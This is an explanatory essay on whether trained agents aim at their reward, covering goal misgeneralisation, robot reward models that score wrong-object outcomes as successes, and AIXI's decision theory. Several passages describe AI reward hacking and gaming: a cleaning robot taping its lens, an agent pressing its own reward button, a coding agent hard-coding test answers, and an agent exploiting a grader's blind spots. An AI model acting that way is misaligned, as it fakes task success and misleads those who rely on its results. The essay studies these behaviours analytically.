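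The essay applies this to an AI that puts away trash while a person presses a button to reward it. The presses strengthen whatever computations led the AI to pick up trash. Later the AI learns that button presses change its behaviour, and it considers pressing the button itself. Turner asks why it would, since nothing in its training has strengthened a preference for button presses. An AI that cares about putting away trash might also avoid the button because it predicts that pressing it would change what it cares about and leave more trash on the floor.

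This is consistent with the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, because real agents don't meet the conditions of those theorems. Q-learning with a table, for instance, converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Turner discusses value iteration, a related method that repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If drugs on the other side of the world carry a huge reward, value iteration will eventually produce a policy of travelling there to take them. But an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so designers won't let it explore that widely. In the robot's case, the Q-learning guarantee applies only if the designer lets the robot tape its lens many times and removes the tape each time.

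*Two notions of a goal* separates the same two processes, the optimisation of an agent during training and the optimisation the agent carries out when it acts. If training stops before deployment, only the second continues afterwards. In an agent that keeps learning, as people do, both happen at once. A deployed robot that still makes Q-learning updates, unlike one with fixed weights, could therefore learn to use the tape years later, after a few accidental successes with it.

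### Goal misgeneralisation

High scores in training don't show what an agent is aiming for. Turner gives the example of an agent that receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal state. If the goal is also the only red object in the environment, the agent's training can equally be described as training to get reward, to reach the goal, or to reach red objects. These descriptions predict different behaviour when the red object is no longer at the goal.

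Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal in training. A standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent could still avoid the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct at every step of training, but it had given the agent no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

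This kind of error also appears without a reward. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started from a robot policy meant to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. Before any reinforcement learning, the policy largely chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, the policy mostly switched to the other cube.

Goal misgeneralisation supports Turner's claim that training on a reward doesn't by itself produce an agent that aims at the reward. But this doesn't mean the agent will aim at the task instead, since the CoinRun agent learned to aim at neither.

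### Agents that may come to aim at the score

Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay is about model-free policy gradients, such as REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used variant that limits how far each update can move the policy. A planner with a learned score predictor differs because it compares plans by their predicted score. It aims at the predictor's output, which comes closer to aiming at the real score as the predictor becomes more accurate.

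Critics also argue that training can lead a policy-gradient learner to aim at the score if it understands how it is trained. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner grades its work from one photograph of the room. A robot that wants a good grade cleans only the area in the picture, so it finishes sooner and cleans that area more thoroughly than a robot that wants a clean floor and spends some of its time under the sofa. It gets higher grades, so training favours it. Whenever the grader makes predictable mistakes, an agent that chooses actions by predicting what will be graded well has an advantage over one that just does the task.

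Turner answers that training can't strengthen an agent's reasoning about its reward until the agent has reasoned this way, acted on it and done better as a result. This is a good argument for an animal or a simple robot, which would start with no idea that it is in training. It is harder to make for a language model that has read a great deal about reinforcement learning before its first reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that pretraining a language model changes the starting point in a way the essay had not analysed. Turner also accepts in the essay that a broad set of tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, because asking what earns reward might help with both mazes and sonnets, while maze-solving skills help only with mazes.

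Agents may therefore differ in whether they want the reward, and good performance can't show whether a particular agent does. For example, a coding agent that writes the expected answers directly into its program to pass a test might want the reward, or it might have learned that passing tests is the task. Distinguishing the two requires a situation in which getting the reward and doing the task take different actions, and the agent has to know that they do.

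### Scores computed from camera images

Robots provide a practical test of scores over inputs, because many researchers now train them on scores that a program computes from raw camera images. One option is to compare the current image with a picture of the finished task. The usual formula comes from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the agent receives a target along with its other inputs. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, gives it as

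r = 0 if ‖φ(s′) − g‖ ≤ ε, and r = −1 otherwise

Here g is the target, φ(s′) is the part of the new state that the target describes, such as the position of a cup, and ε is the tolerance. If g is an image, φ has to extract comparable features from the camera image, and the agent scores well when its camera image resembles the target.

Resemblance can be a poor guide to usefulness even when a goal image only tells the robot what to do and doesn't score it. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) tested two pretrained robot policies with pictures of finished tasks made by several image editors. The editors with the best overall image quality, Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5, led to lower task success than much smaller models that the researchers had fine-tuned for this purpose. The gap was wider on tasks with several steps.

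Most of the recent work uses vision-language models, which take in images and text and can rate how well a video matches a written instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to rate robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most robot datasets contain mainly successes, so the team created failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting it off early. They then trained a robot arm on two tasks with three sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

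| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, one success changes the success rate by five percentage points, so small differences mean little. But the larger gaps match the models' accuracy on a separate set of videos, where RoboReward 8B was off by 0.67 of a level on average and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 in simulation between the accuracy of a learned reward and the success of the policy it trained. In those simulations, a learned classifier of success or failure worked much worse than a learned score for partial progress.

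### Success for the wrong object

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, found that the smaller RoboReward model often gave the maximum score when the robot had done something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. The training system then ended the episode as a success and reinforced the mistake. Their model, Robometer, learned from over a million robot and human videos, including failures and videos paired with the wrong instruction. In about 45 minutes of training on a real robot, Robometer's rewards raised success on a simple task from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and didn't improve with RoboReward. Success also rose from 20 to 70 per cent in a further experiment with DreamZero, a model-based system.

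Luo and colleagues then found the same weakness in Robometer. In their simulated task, a robot has to open the middle drawer when the one above it is already partly open. They trained the policy with PPO and checked what the robot had done using the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer couldn't access. The starting policy opened the correct drawer in 17 per cent of runs. In another 14 per cent, it failed the task and opened the upper drawer further instead. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of this error by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of success raised them by 13.9 and 1.6 points. RoboReward 8B produced the same pattern as Robometer.

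The researchers next ran these policies on a real robot without any further training, with 120 trials in each row:

| Reward during training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The robot did not need scores to choose its actions in these trials, because the preference for the wrong drawer was already in its policy's weights. This shows that a score can shape an agent's behaviour without the agent having to aim for a high score.

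The usual checks would have missed the problem. Success went up during training, and Robometer seemed accurate because it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But in most of the failures, the robot achieved very little. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure dropped to 54 per cent, close to chance. Robometer's scores depended much more on whether the robot had opened a drawer than on which one, even though the images showed which drawer had moved. This differs from the two-houses example, where the information was missing.

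### Why the right and wrong behaviour rise together

The explanation uses a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy changes the probability of each run to

P(run) ∝ P₀(run) × e^(r/β)

where P₀ is its probability under the starting policy and r is its score. With a strong penalty, a type of run becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average over all runs. It doesn't have to score higher than a success.

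For the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all runs, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. As a rough illustration, if every run had the average score of its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while other failures would fall from 69 to 47 per cent. The real training runs ended with about 27 per cent successes and 25 per cent wrong-drawer failures.

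Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training. In the cube-stacking task, the policy chose by position, so the two cubes competed directly, and under the rule training should favour whichever position Robometer scored higher. They predicted a problem in one of three arrangements, and in that arrangement training on Robometer's scores raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent. In the other two, the share fell from 18 per cent to zero.

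Stronger optimisation can make the outcome worse. In a restricted version of the drawer task, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that guide its movements. One training algorithm concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, which mostly opened the wrong drawer, and success fell below its starting level. Restricted training also produced more wrong-object failures under LIV, an older image score that measures how well the last frame matches the instruction.

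### Reducing false successes

A success classifier can also give a reward too early. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, asked an ordinary vision-language model whether a simulated robot had finished its task. When the task was to move a can, the model recognised every success, but it also reported success for 26.1 per cent of the clips in which the task was unfinished, often when the robot had only picked the can up. For another task, fitting a nut, they trained a policy on the model's answers alone. The reward rose steadily during training, but the policy never completed the task.

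Their remedy is to rewrite the question. They take a few demonstrations, cut each one off at every point, and label the clips as finished or unfinished. A second vision-language model then proposes new wordings, and the system keeps those that reduce the errors, giving the recognition of true successes a weight of only 0.01. After this, false successes on the can task fell to zero, but the model missed 31.2 per cent of the real ones. Even so, policies trained on the new answers succeeded more often. A real robot putting a lid on a pot succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than with the original question, and about as often as with a hand-written test of success.

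The zero comes from unfinished parts of expert demonstrations, though, and a policy in training makes mistakes that no expert would. Some of the best wordings were also factually wrong, including one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because it looked red to the model. Wording can also cause errors. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that a vision-language model can give different rewards to the same robot run when someone paraphrases the instruction.

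Luo and colleagues tried two remedies for the wrong-object problem. The first was a success classifier for the drawer task, trained on labels from the simulator. It gave wrong-drawer failures below-average scores, and training on it raised success without making those failures more common. The second kept Robometer but changed the images it received. After each run, the simulator returned every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position and rendered the images again for Robometer. A run that opened only the wrong drawer then looked like one in which nothing had happened. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-cube failures had reached 69 per cent, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the right drawer in 18.3 per cent of trials and failed with the wrong one in 10.8 per cent.

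Both remedies use information that the camera doesn't supply. The classifier needs labels of what really happened, and the new images need a simulator that can put the objects back.

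## The ideal agent with a utility over input histories, and what is proved about it

Training an agent on a score may or may not produce an agent that aims at that score. AIXI aims at its score by definition and has unlimited computing power, so theorems about it show what follows from the aim alone. They cover whether a best policy exists, whether any program could find it, and how well the agent scores in an environment it doesn't know. They don't show that a high score brings about the outcome it is meant to measure, such as a clean floor.

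### AIXI's decision rule

In the simplest version, which Hutter writes in one line, AIXI has a lifetime of m steps and at step k chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each max or Σ ranges over the variable in the brackets after it, and "arg max" means the action that gives the highest result. The last sum covers every program q that outputs the inputs x₁…xₘ in response to the actions a₁…aₘ.

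The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program is a complete hypothesis about the environment. It runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It reads the agent's actions one at a time and sends the agent an input after each one. The programs are deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always produces the same inputs. Random environments need no separate treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them.

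The weight of a program q is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1024, and a 13-bit program has an eighth of that. The weight is the probability of producing the program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. No valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights never add up to more than 1. This prior favours simple hypotheses without excluding any computable one.

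AIXI learns by permanently removing from its sum every program that mispredicts an input, such as one that predicts a camera reading of 0 when the camera reads 1. The remaining programs keep their original weights, so if a 10-bit and a 13-bit program both fit the history, the shorter one counts eight times as much, however long the history is.

The rest of the formula describes planning. The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the end of the agent's lifetime. AIXI works backwards from the last step, averaging over the inputs it might receive and maximizing over the actions it could choose. The order of these operations matters because a later action can depend on an earlier input.

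For example, suppose two steps are left and two programs remain, with weights of 1/8 and 1/16, which makes their probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. In the first program, pulling the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and pulling the right lever gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. AIXI pulls the left lever first and switches if the reward is 0, for an expected total of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would do best by pulling the left lever twice, for an expected total of 4/3.

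### A utility in place of the reward sum

If AIXI has a finite lifetime m, a designer can turn it into a utility maximiser by replacing the sum of rewards [rₖ + … + rₘ] with U(a₁x₁…aₘxₘ). There are finitely many histories of length m, so there is always a policy with the highest expected utility.

An optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to exist if the agent runs forever. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which an agent can wait or act at each step. It receives 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t, and nothing if it never acts. Acting at step 2 is worth 0.5, for example, and acting at step 100 is worth 0.99. The agent always does better by waiting one more step before acting, but it gets 0 if it waits forever, so no policy is optimal.

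Wyeth and Hutter exclude cases like this by requiring the utility function to be continuous. For any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share its first n steps must converge to the utility of that history as n grows. The distant future can therefore make only a small difference to utility. A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 meets the condition, because the rewards after step n can add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), which is less than 0.0003 at γ = 0.9 and n = 100. The waiting example fails the condition because, however long the agent has waited, it could still get almost 1 by acting later or 0 by never acting.

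Continuity ensures that an optimal policy exists as long as the agent has finitely many actions and inputs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible value.
2. There are only finitely many ways to behave over the first step, so infinitely many of these policies behave the same way there. Keep those and discard the rest.
3. Repeat this for the first two steps, then the first three, and so on. The shared behaviour defines a single policy.
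4. By continuity, policies that agree for a long time have nearly equal values, so this policy reaches the highest value.

Applied to the waiting example, the first three steps produce the policy of waiting forever, which is worth 0. Only the last step fails.

The condition excludes some goals that are easy to state, such as "the camera reads 1 infinitely often", which is not continuous because no finite number of steps can settle whether it is true. It allows goals that depend on finitely many steps or that give later steps less and less weight.

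### Programs that stop producing inputs

Some programs output a few inputs and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all of them, so AIXI's prior has to include them. As a result, its probabilities for the next input can add up to less than 1. Probabilities with this kind of gap form a semimeasure, and the missing amount is the semimeasure loss. If P(h) is the probability of the history so far and a is the next action, the loss is

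L = P(h) − Σₓ P(hax)

An agent that maximises rewards can usually ignore the missing probability, since a program that has stopped adds no more rewards. With a general utility function, the designer has to decide what the missing probability means.

Suppose the next input is the last that matters. AIXI's programs assign probability 0.4 to an input of 0, which has utility 1, and 0.4 to an input of 1, which has utility 3. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of programs that have stopped.

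On one reading, the agent may die, so the utility function must assign a value to histories that end early. If death has a utility of 0, the expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, which formalized this reading by treating the loss as the chance of entering a state where every later reward is 0. An agent whose rewards are always negative would try to reach such a state.

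On the other reading, semimeasure loss represents ignorance. The interaction will continue, but some hypotheses do not predict how. Wyeth and Hutter consider this reading equally natural, and know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. The missing 0.2 could then be split between the two inputs in any proportion. A cautious agent might assign all of it to the worse input, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. An agent could instead scale up the known probabilities to 0.5 each, for an expected utility of 2.0.

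The cautious calculation is a Choquet integral, a way of taking averages when probabilities don't add up to 1. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

∫ P(U ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upwards

At each level b, the integral counts only the guaranteed probability that the utility reaches b. In the example, both inputs reach every level up to 1, so this part contributes 1 × 1. Only an input of 1 reaches the levels from 1 to 3, and its guaranteed probability is 0.4, so this part contributes 0.4 × 2. The total is again 1.8. Wyeth and Hutter show that the integral equals the lowest expected utility under any full probability distribution that fits the semimeasure.

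### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment has a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t). Always taking the safe action is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An agent that always takes the risky action receives the reward at step t only if it has survived t risks, which has a probability of 2^(−t). The value is

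2 × (1/2 × 1/2) + 2 × (1/4 × 1/4) + … = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3

The risky action has the same expected reward on the step itself, because a 50% chance of 2 is worth as much as a certain 1. The difference comes entirely from the later rewards, which the agent may not live to collect.

An agent that treats the loss as ignorance and assumes the worst prefers the risky action to the safe one, reversing the ranking it would have if it treated the loss as death. Rewards here are always 1 or 2, so the worst possible continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, not 0. When predictions stop before step t, this continuation is worth 2^(−t) + 2^(−t−1) + … = 2^(1−t). Weighting these amounts by the probability that predictions stop at each point and adding them raises the value of the risky policy from 2/3 to 4/3.

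If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the two readings give the same value. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value in this case. They accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to redistribute the missing probability.

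### What a program could compute

No program can compute AIXI's actions exactly. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, gives three obstacles: some candidate programs never finish, there are infinitely many candidates, and the values of the actions are real numbers. The third is an obstacle because a program that compares two equal values digit by digit will never find a difference, so it will never stop.

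Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could make guesses that eventually settle on the right action but could never confirm that they had settled. Wyeth and Hutter attribute a weaker result to later work, which covers only policies whose value is within a chosen distance of the optimum.

A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a series of estimates that only rise towards it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value of the best policy has this property if the utility function is continuous, never negative and also lower semicomputable. The program can keep running more hypotheses for longer, using the worst case for any that haven't yet produced an output. New outputs can't be worse than that, so the estimate never has to fall.

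The death reading does not have this property in general. If rewards are negative, finding that a program continues can lower the value of a history that seemed to have ended, so an earlier estimate may have been too high.

Several computable agents approximate AIXI. Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs up to a fixed length and gives each a fixed amount of time per step, but Hutter acknowledges that it is still intractable. Katayama removes the length limit by writing the hypotheses in a language where every program finishes, and computes their total weight digit by digit. To avoid ties, he sets the last digits of the prior probabilities at random. This makes the whole agent exactly computable with probability 1, but the result does not cover how fast the agent runs.

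MC-AIXI-CTW, the practical version Hutter reports, predicts inputs with a method from data compression and samples possible futures instead of searching all of them. Starting without the rules, it learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and Pacman by trial and error.

### Utilities without an upper limit

Expected utility is finite if the utility function is bounded. If the function is unbounded, de Blanc proved that an agent like AIXI can't use expected utility to compare policies.

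The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can compute a positive lower bound on each probability. Second, the utility function is computably unbounded, meaning that for any number, a program can find a finite string of inputs that guarantees at least that much utility. For example, the utility might be the number that the inputs spell out in binary. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If the function is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is minus infinity or undefined.

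The proof relies on utilities growing faster than probabilities shrink. For any number n that a program can output, there is an environment that repeats the history so far and then delivers inputs worth at least n, whatever the agent does. The environment's probability depends on the length of the program that describes it, and short programs can describe enormous numbers. A 60-bit program has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸, so if its environment delivers a utility of 10¹⁰⁰, it adds more than 10⁸¹ to the expected utility.

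De Blanc shows that infinitely many environments have a probability and a utility whose product is at least 1, so the sum of these products can't be finite. Put all programs in a numbered list, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No computable function can stay above B(n). If one did, a program could look up its own position n in the list, compute the function there and output the result plus one. That output would be larger than B(n), which is impossible because the program is one of the first n. The reciprocals of the probabilities have a computable upper bound, so B(n) exceeds that bound infinitely often. Each time it does, some environment has a product of at least 1.

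Experience doesn't help, because the construction works after any history. The environments in the proof agree with everything the agent has seen and differ only in what comes next. The agent's actions don't affect these environments, so they add the same infinite amount to the value of every policy.

This theorem does not apply to Wyeth and Hutter's agent because its utility function is continuous, and any continuous utility function over infinite histories is bounded when there are finitely many actions and inputs. The theorem does not apply to standard AIXI either, because AIXI's rewards are bounded and either a finite lifetime or discounting keeps their total finite.

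### Pareto optimality

By definition, no policy scores higher than AIXI on average across all computable environments, weighted as AIXI weights them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore describes AIXI as the upper limit of an intelligence measure based on this average. But a high average doesn't guarantee a good result in the particular environment where an agent has to act.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy scores at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. A specialized agent can still outperform AIXI in the environments it was designed for. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car that starts out with knowledge about roads, which would make it safer to ride in than a car controlled by AIXI. The self-driving car would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

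*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) then showed that Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish between policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For policy B to dominate policy A, B must score at least as high in every environment and higher in at least one, so the two must act differently after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's next action, and 0 forever if it doesn't. A scores higher than B there, so B doesn't dominate A. This environment is computable even if A isn't, because it only needs to store one finite history and one action.

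A cleaning robot that spins in circles is therefore Pareto optimal, since some computable environment rewards spinning and punishes everything else.

### Priors that lock in bad behaviour

AIXI's weights depend on the universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The choice of machine matters little if the agent only predicts a computable sequence of bits, because changing the machine then changes the maximum number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter found that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

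The main example is the dogmatic prior, which is built from any computable policy, such as one that keeps a cleaning robot still, and a small number ε. An environment called "hell" behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but once the agent does anything else, all later rewards are 0. The dogmatic prior gives hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture ε/(1 + ε).

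With ε = 0.01, hell has probability about 0.99. An agent that leaves the policy can expect at most 0.0099 per step, because it gets nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise. A floor left alone is clean with probability 0.1, so the robot expects about 0.1 per step from standing still. It never cleans, although cleaning would earn 0.8. Experience can't correct this, because hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same inputs until the robot moves.

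The agent acts optimally under its own prior, and it accurately predicts what follows the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns the value of its own policy while following it, but in general not the value of actions it never takes. In a task that rewards correct predictions of the next bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing.

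A prior can also make AIXI indifferent between all policies if the agent's lifetime is finite. The universal machine that defines the prior uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's m actions. Every scramble is equally likely, so the agent's choice of action does not affect the inputs it expects.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter suggest treating them as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to allow only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short translation programs. A machine with a dogmatic prior can still qualify, because setting ε = 0.01 adds only seven bits in one direction, and few bits are needed in the other if the policy is simple. The proposal also doesn't specify which machine is the standard.

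Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent but accepts that a bad prior can prevent it from ever acting optimally.

### Learning to act optimally

A more demanding test is whether the agent eventually acts as well as possible in whatever environment it faces. After each history h, compare the best value achievable from that point with the value of the agent's own policy:

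V\*(h) − V^π(h)

A policy is asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero as the history grows, in every environment of the class. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to go to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's running average go to zero with probability 1, and asymptotic optimality in mean requires that its expected value go to zero.

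Leike and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It fails because it can stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action's reward staying at 0 forever, and spreads the rest over the steps at which the reward of 1 could start, with 1/4 on the first step.

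At the first step, the agent should try the uncertain action. If the action works, the agent gets 1 from then on, and if it fails, the agent loses one step and returns to the safe action. With values measured as discounted averages per step, the expected value of trying is at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe.

Suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the action will ever give a reward is now 1/103, so another attempt is worth at most 1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.45, or about 0.455. This is below 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving a reward at step 150, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on, even though it made the best choice given its prior.

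Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) showed in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that a small change solves this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities, and acts as if it were true, instead of averaging over all of them. It draws again after one effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the discounted reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the discount weight.

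In the two-action example, the hypothesis that reward starts at step 150 keeps a small but positive probability after the failure at step 100. The agent will eventually draw it, try the action and find that it gives reward. In general, the true environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps returning to the policy that is optimal in that environment until its predictions under that policy become accurate. A hypothesis that wrongly predicts a better outcome loses its probability when the agent acts on it.

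Leike and colleagues proved optimality in mean but did not estimate how long learning takes. The theorem holds for any countable class of environments that includes the true one, so it doesn't depend on a good choice of prior.

Strong asymptotic optimality took longer to achieve. Leike and Hutter's paper had listed it as impossible, but Leike and colleagues specify that the impossibility applies to deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which decides at random when to explore and explores more often when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. The paper left open whether any agent can achieve this with a horizon that grows without limit. It also reports experiments in which Inq's way of exploring was practical and effective for agents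 that choose among a manageable class of hypotheses.

All these agents plan with explicit models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduced AIQI, the first agent with a similar guarantee that does not use such a model. AIQI learns to predict future scores directly, as Q-learning does. It eventually comes within a chosen distance ε of the optimal value if its prior gives some weight to the truth.

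For the cleaning robot, asymptotic optimality guarantees the wrong behaviour. At γ = 0.9, if nobody removes the tape, taping the lens is worth 1 point more than cleaning forever, so a robot that only cleaned would always fall short of the best available value. A strongly asymptotically optimal robot must converge to that value, so it will tape its lens with probability 1. AIXI with a dogmatic prior in favour of cleaning would leave the tape alone, and so would not be asymptotically optimal.

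### The danger of trying everything

The definition measures the gap from the agent's current position onward. If the robot falls down the stairs and breaks, every action scores 0 from then on. Its policy is then as good as any other, so the gap is zero. Asymptotic optimality therefore doesn't penalise irreversible accidents.

A stricter measure is regret, which is how much less total reward an agent gets than if it had followed the best policy for its environment from the start. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no agent can keep its regret growing more slowly than time in every environment, because some environments contain traps it can't escape. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time only for environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Much of reinforcement learning similarly assumes that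 the agent can get from any state to any other.

Cohen and colleagues showed that without this assumption, thorough exploration is likely to be fatal. Their result covers a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment where no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. For any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses any recurring opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or eventually unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to be unable to destroy itself. A slightly weaker version applies to weakly optimal agents.

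The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only ten times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. There is a computable environment that matches the true one so far but gives maximal rewards forever after the eleventh attempt. The agent has to do well in that environment too, but if it never makes the eleventh attempt, it repeatedly falls short there by a fixed amount. The same argument applies to any other finite number of attempts, so the agent can never stop trying that course of action for good.

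Suppose one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time it is tried. The agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001, fewer than one agent in 20,000 would survive 10,000 attempts.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong aim in a dangerous world, and that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seems reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never found out. However, an agent that stops exploring keeps any errors in its prior about the actions it hasn't tried.

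Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. Mentee acts on its own beliefs most of the time and lets the mentor choose an action when it expects to learn enough from doing so. If its effective horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible states, it outperformed both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

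Mentee's safety depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous experiments. Its guarantee sets only a minimum for its score, and it still maximises expected reward when it acts on its own. Even if the mentor always cleans and never shows the robot how to tape its lens, the robot will tape it if its model predicts that doing so will produce more 1s.

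## Whether scored inputs are enough for general intelligence

AIXI gets the best possible average score across all computable environments, but it has unlimited computing power. Some researchers argue that a practical agent could acquire the abilities it needs just by learning to maximise a score. On this view, a designer would not need to build vision, memory and language separately, because an agent could only score well in a rich environment by developing them. The argument is about ability, and an agent that became very capable in this way could still do something its designer never wanted, as the cleaning robot does when it tapes over its lens.

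### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To measure this, they needed a way to tell any agent its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words wouldn't work for agents that can't understand the explanation, such as dogs. They chose a reward instead, because each environment can then set its own goal.

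The measure adds up an agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. As in AIXI's prior, each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The definition limits total reward instead of using a discount factor, because a fixed discount factor also fixes how far ahead the agent plans (about 20 steps at γ = 0.95), and some tasks require planning further ahead.

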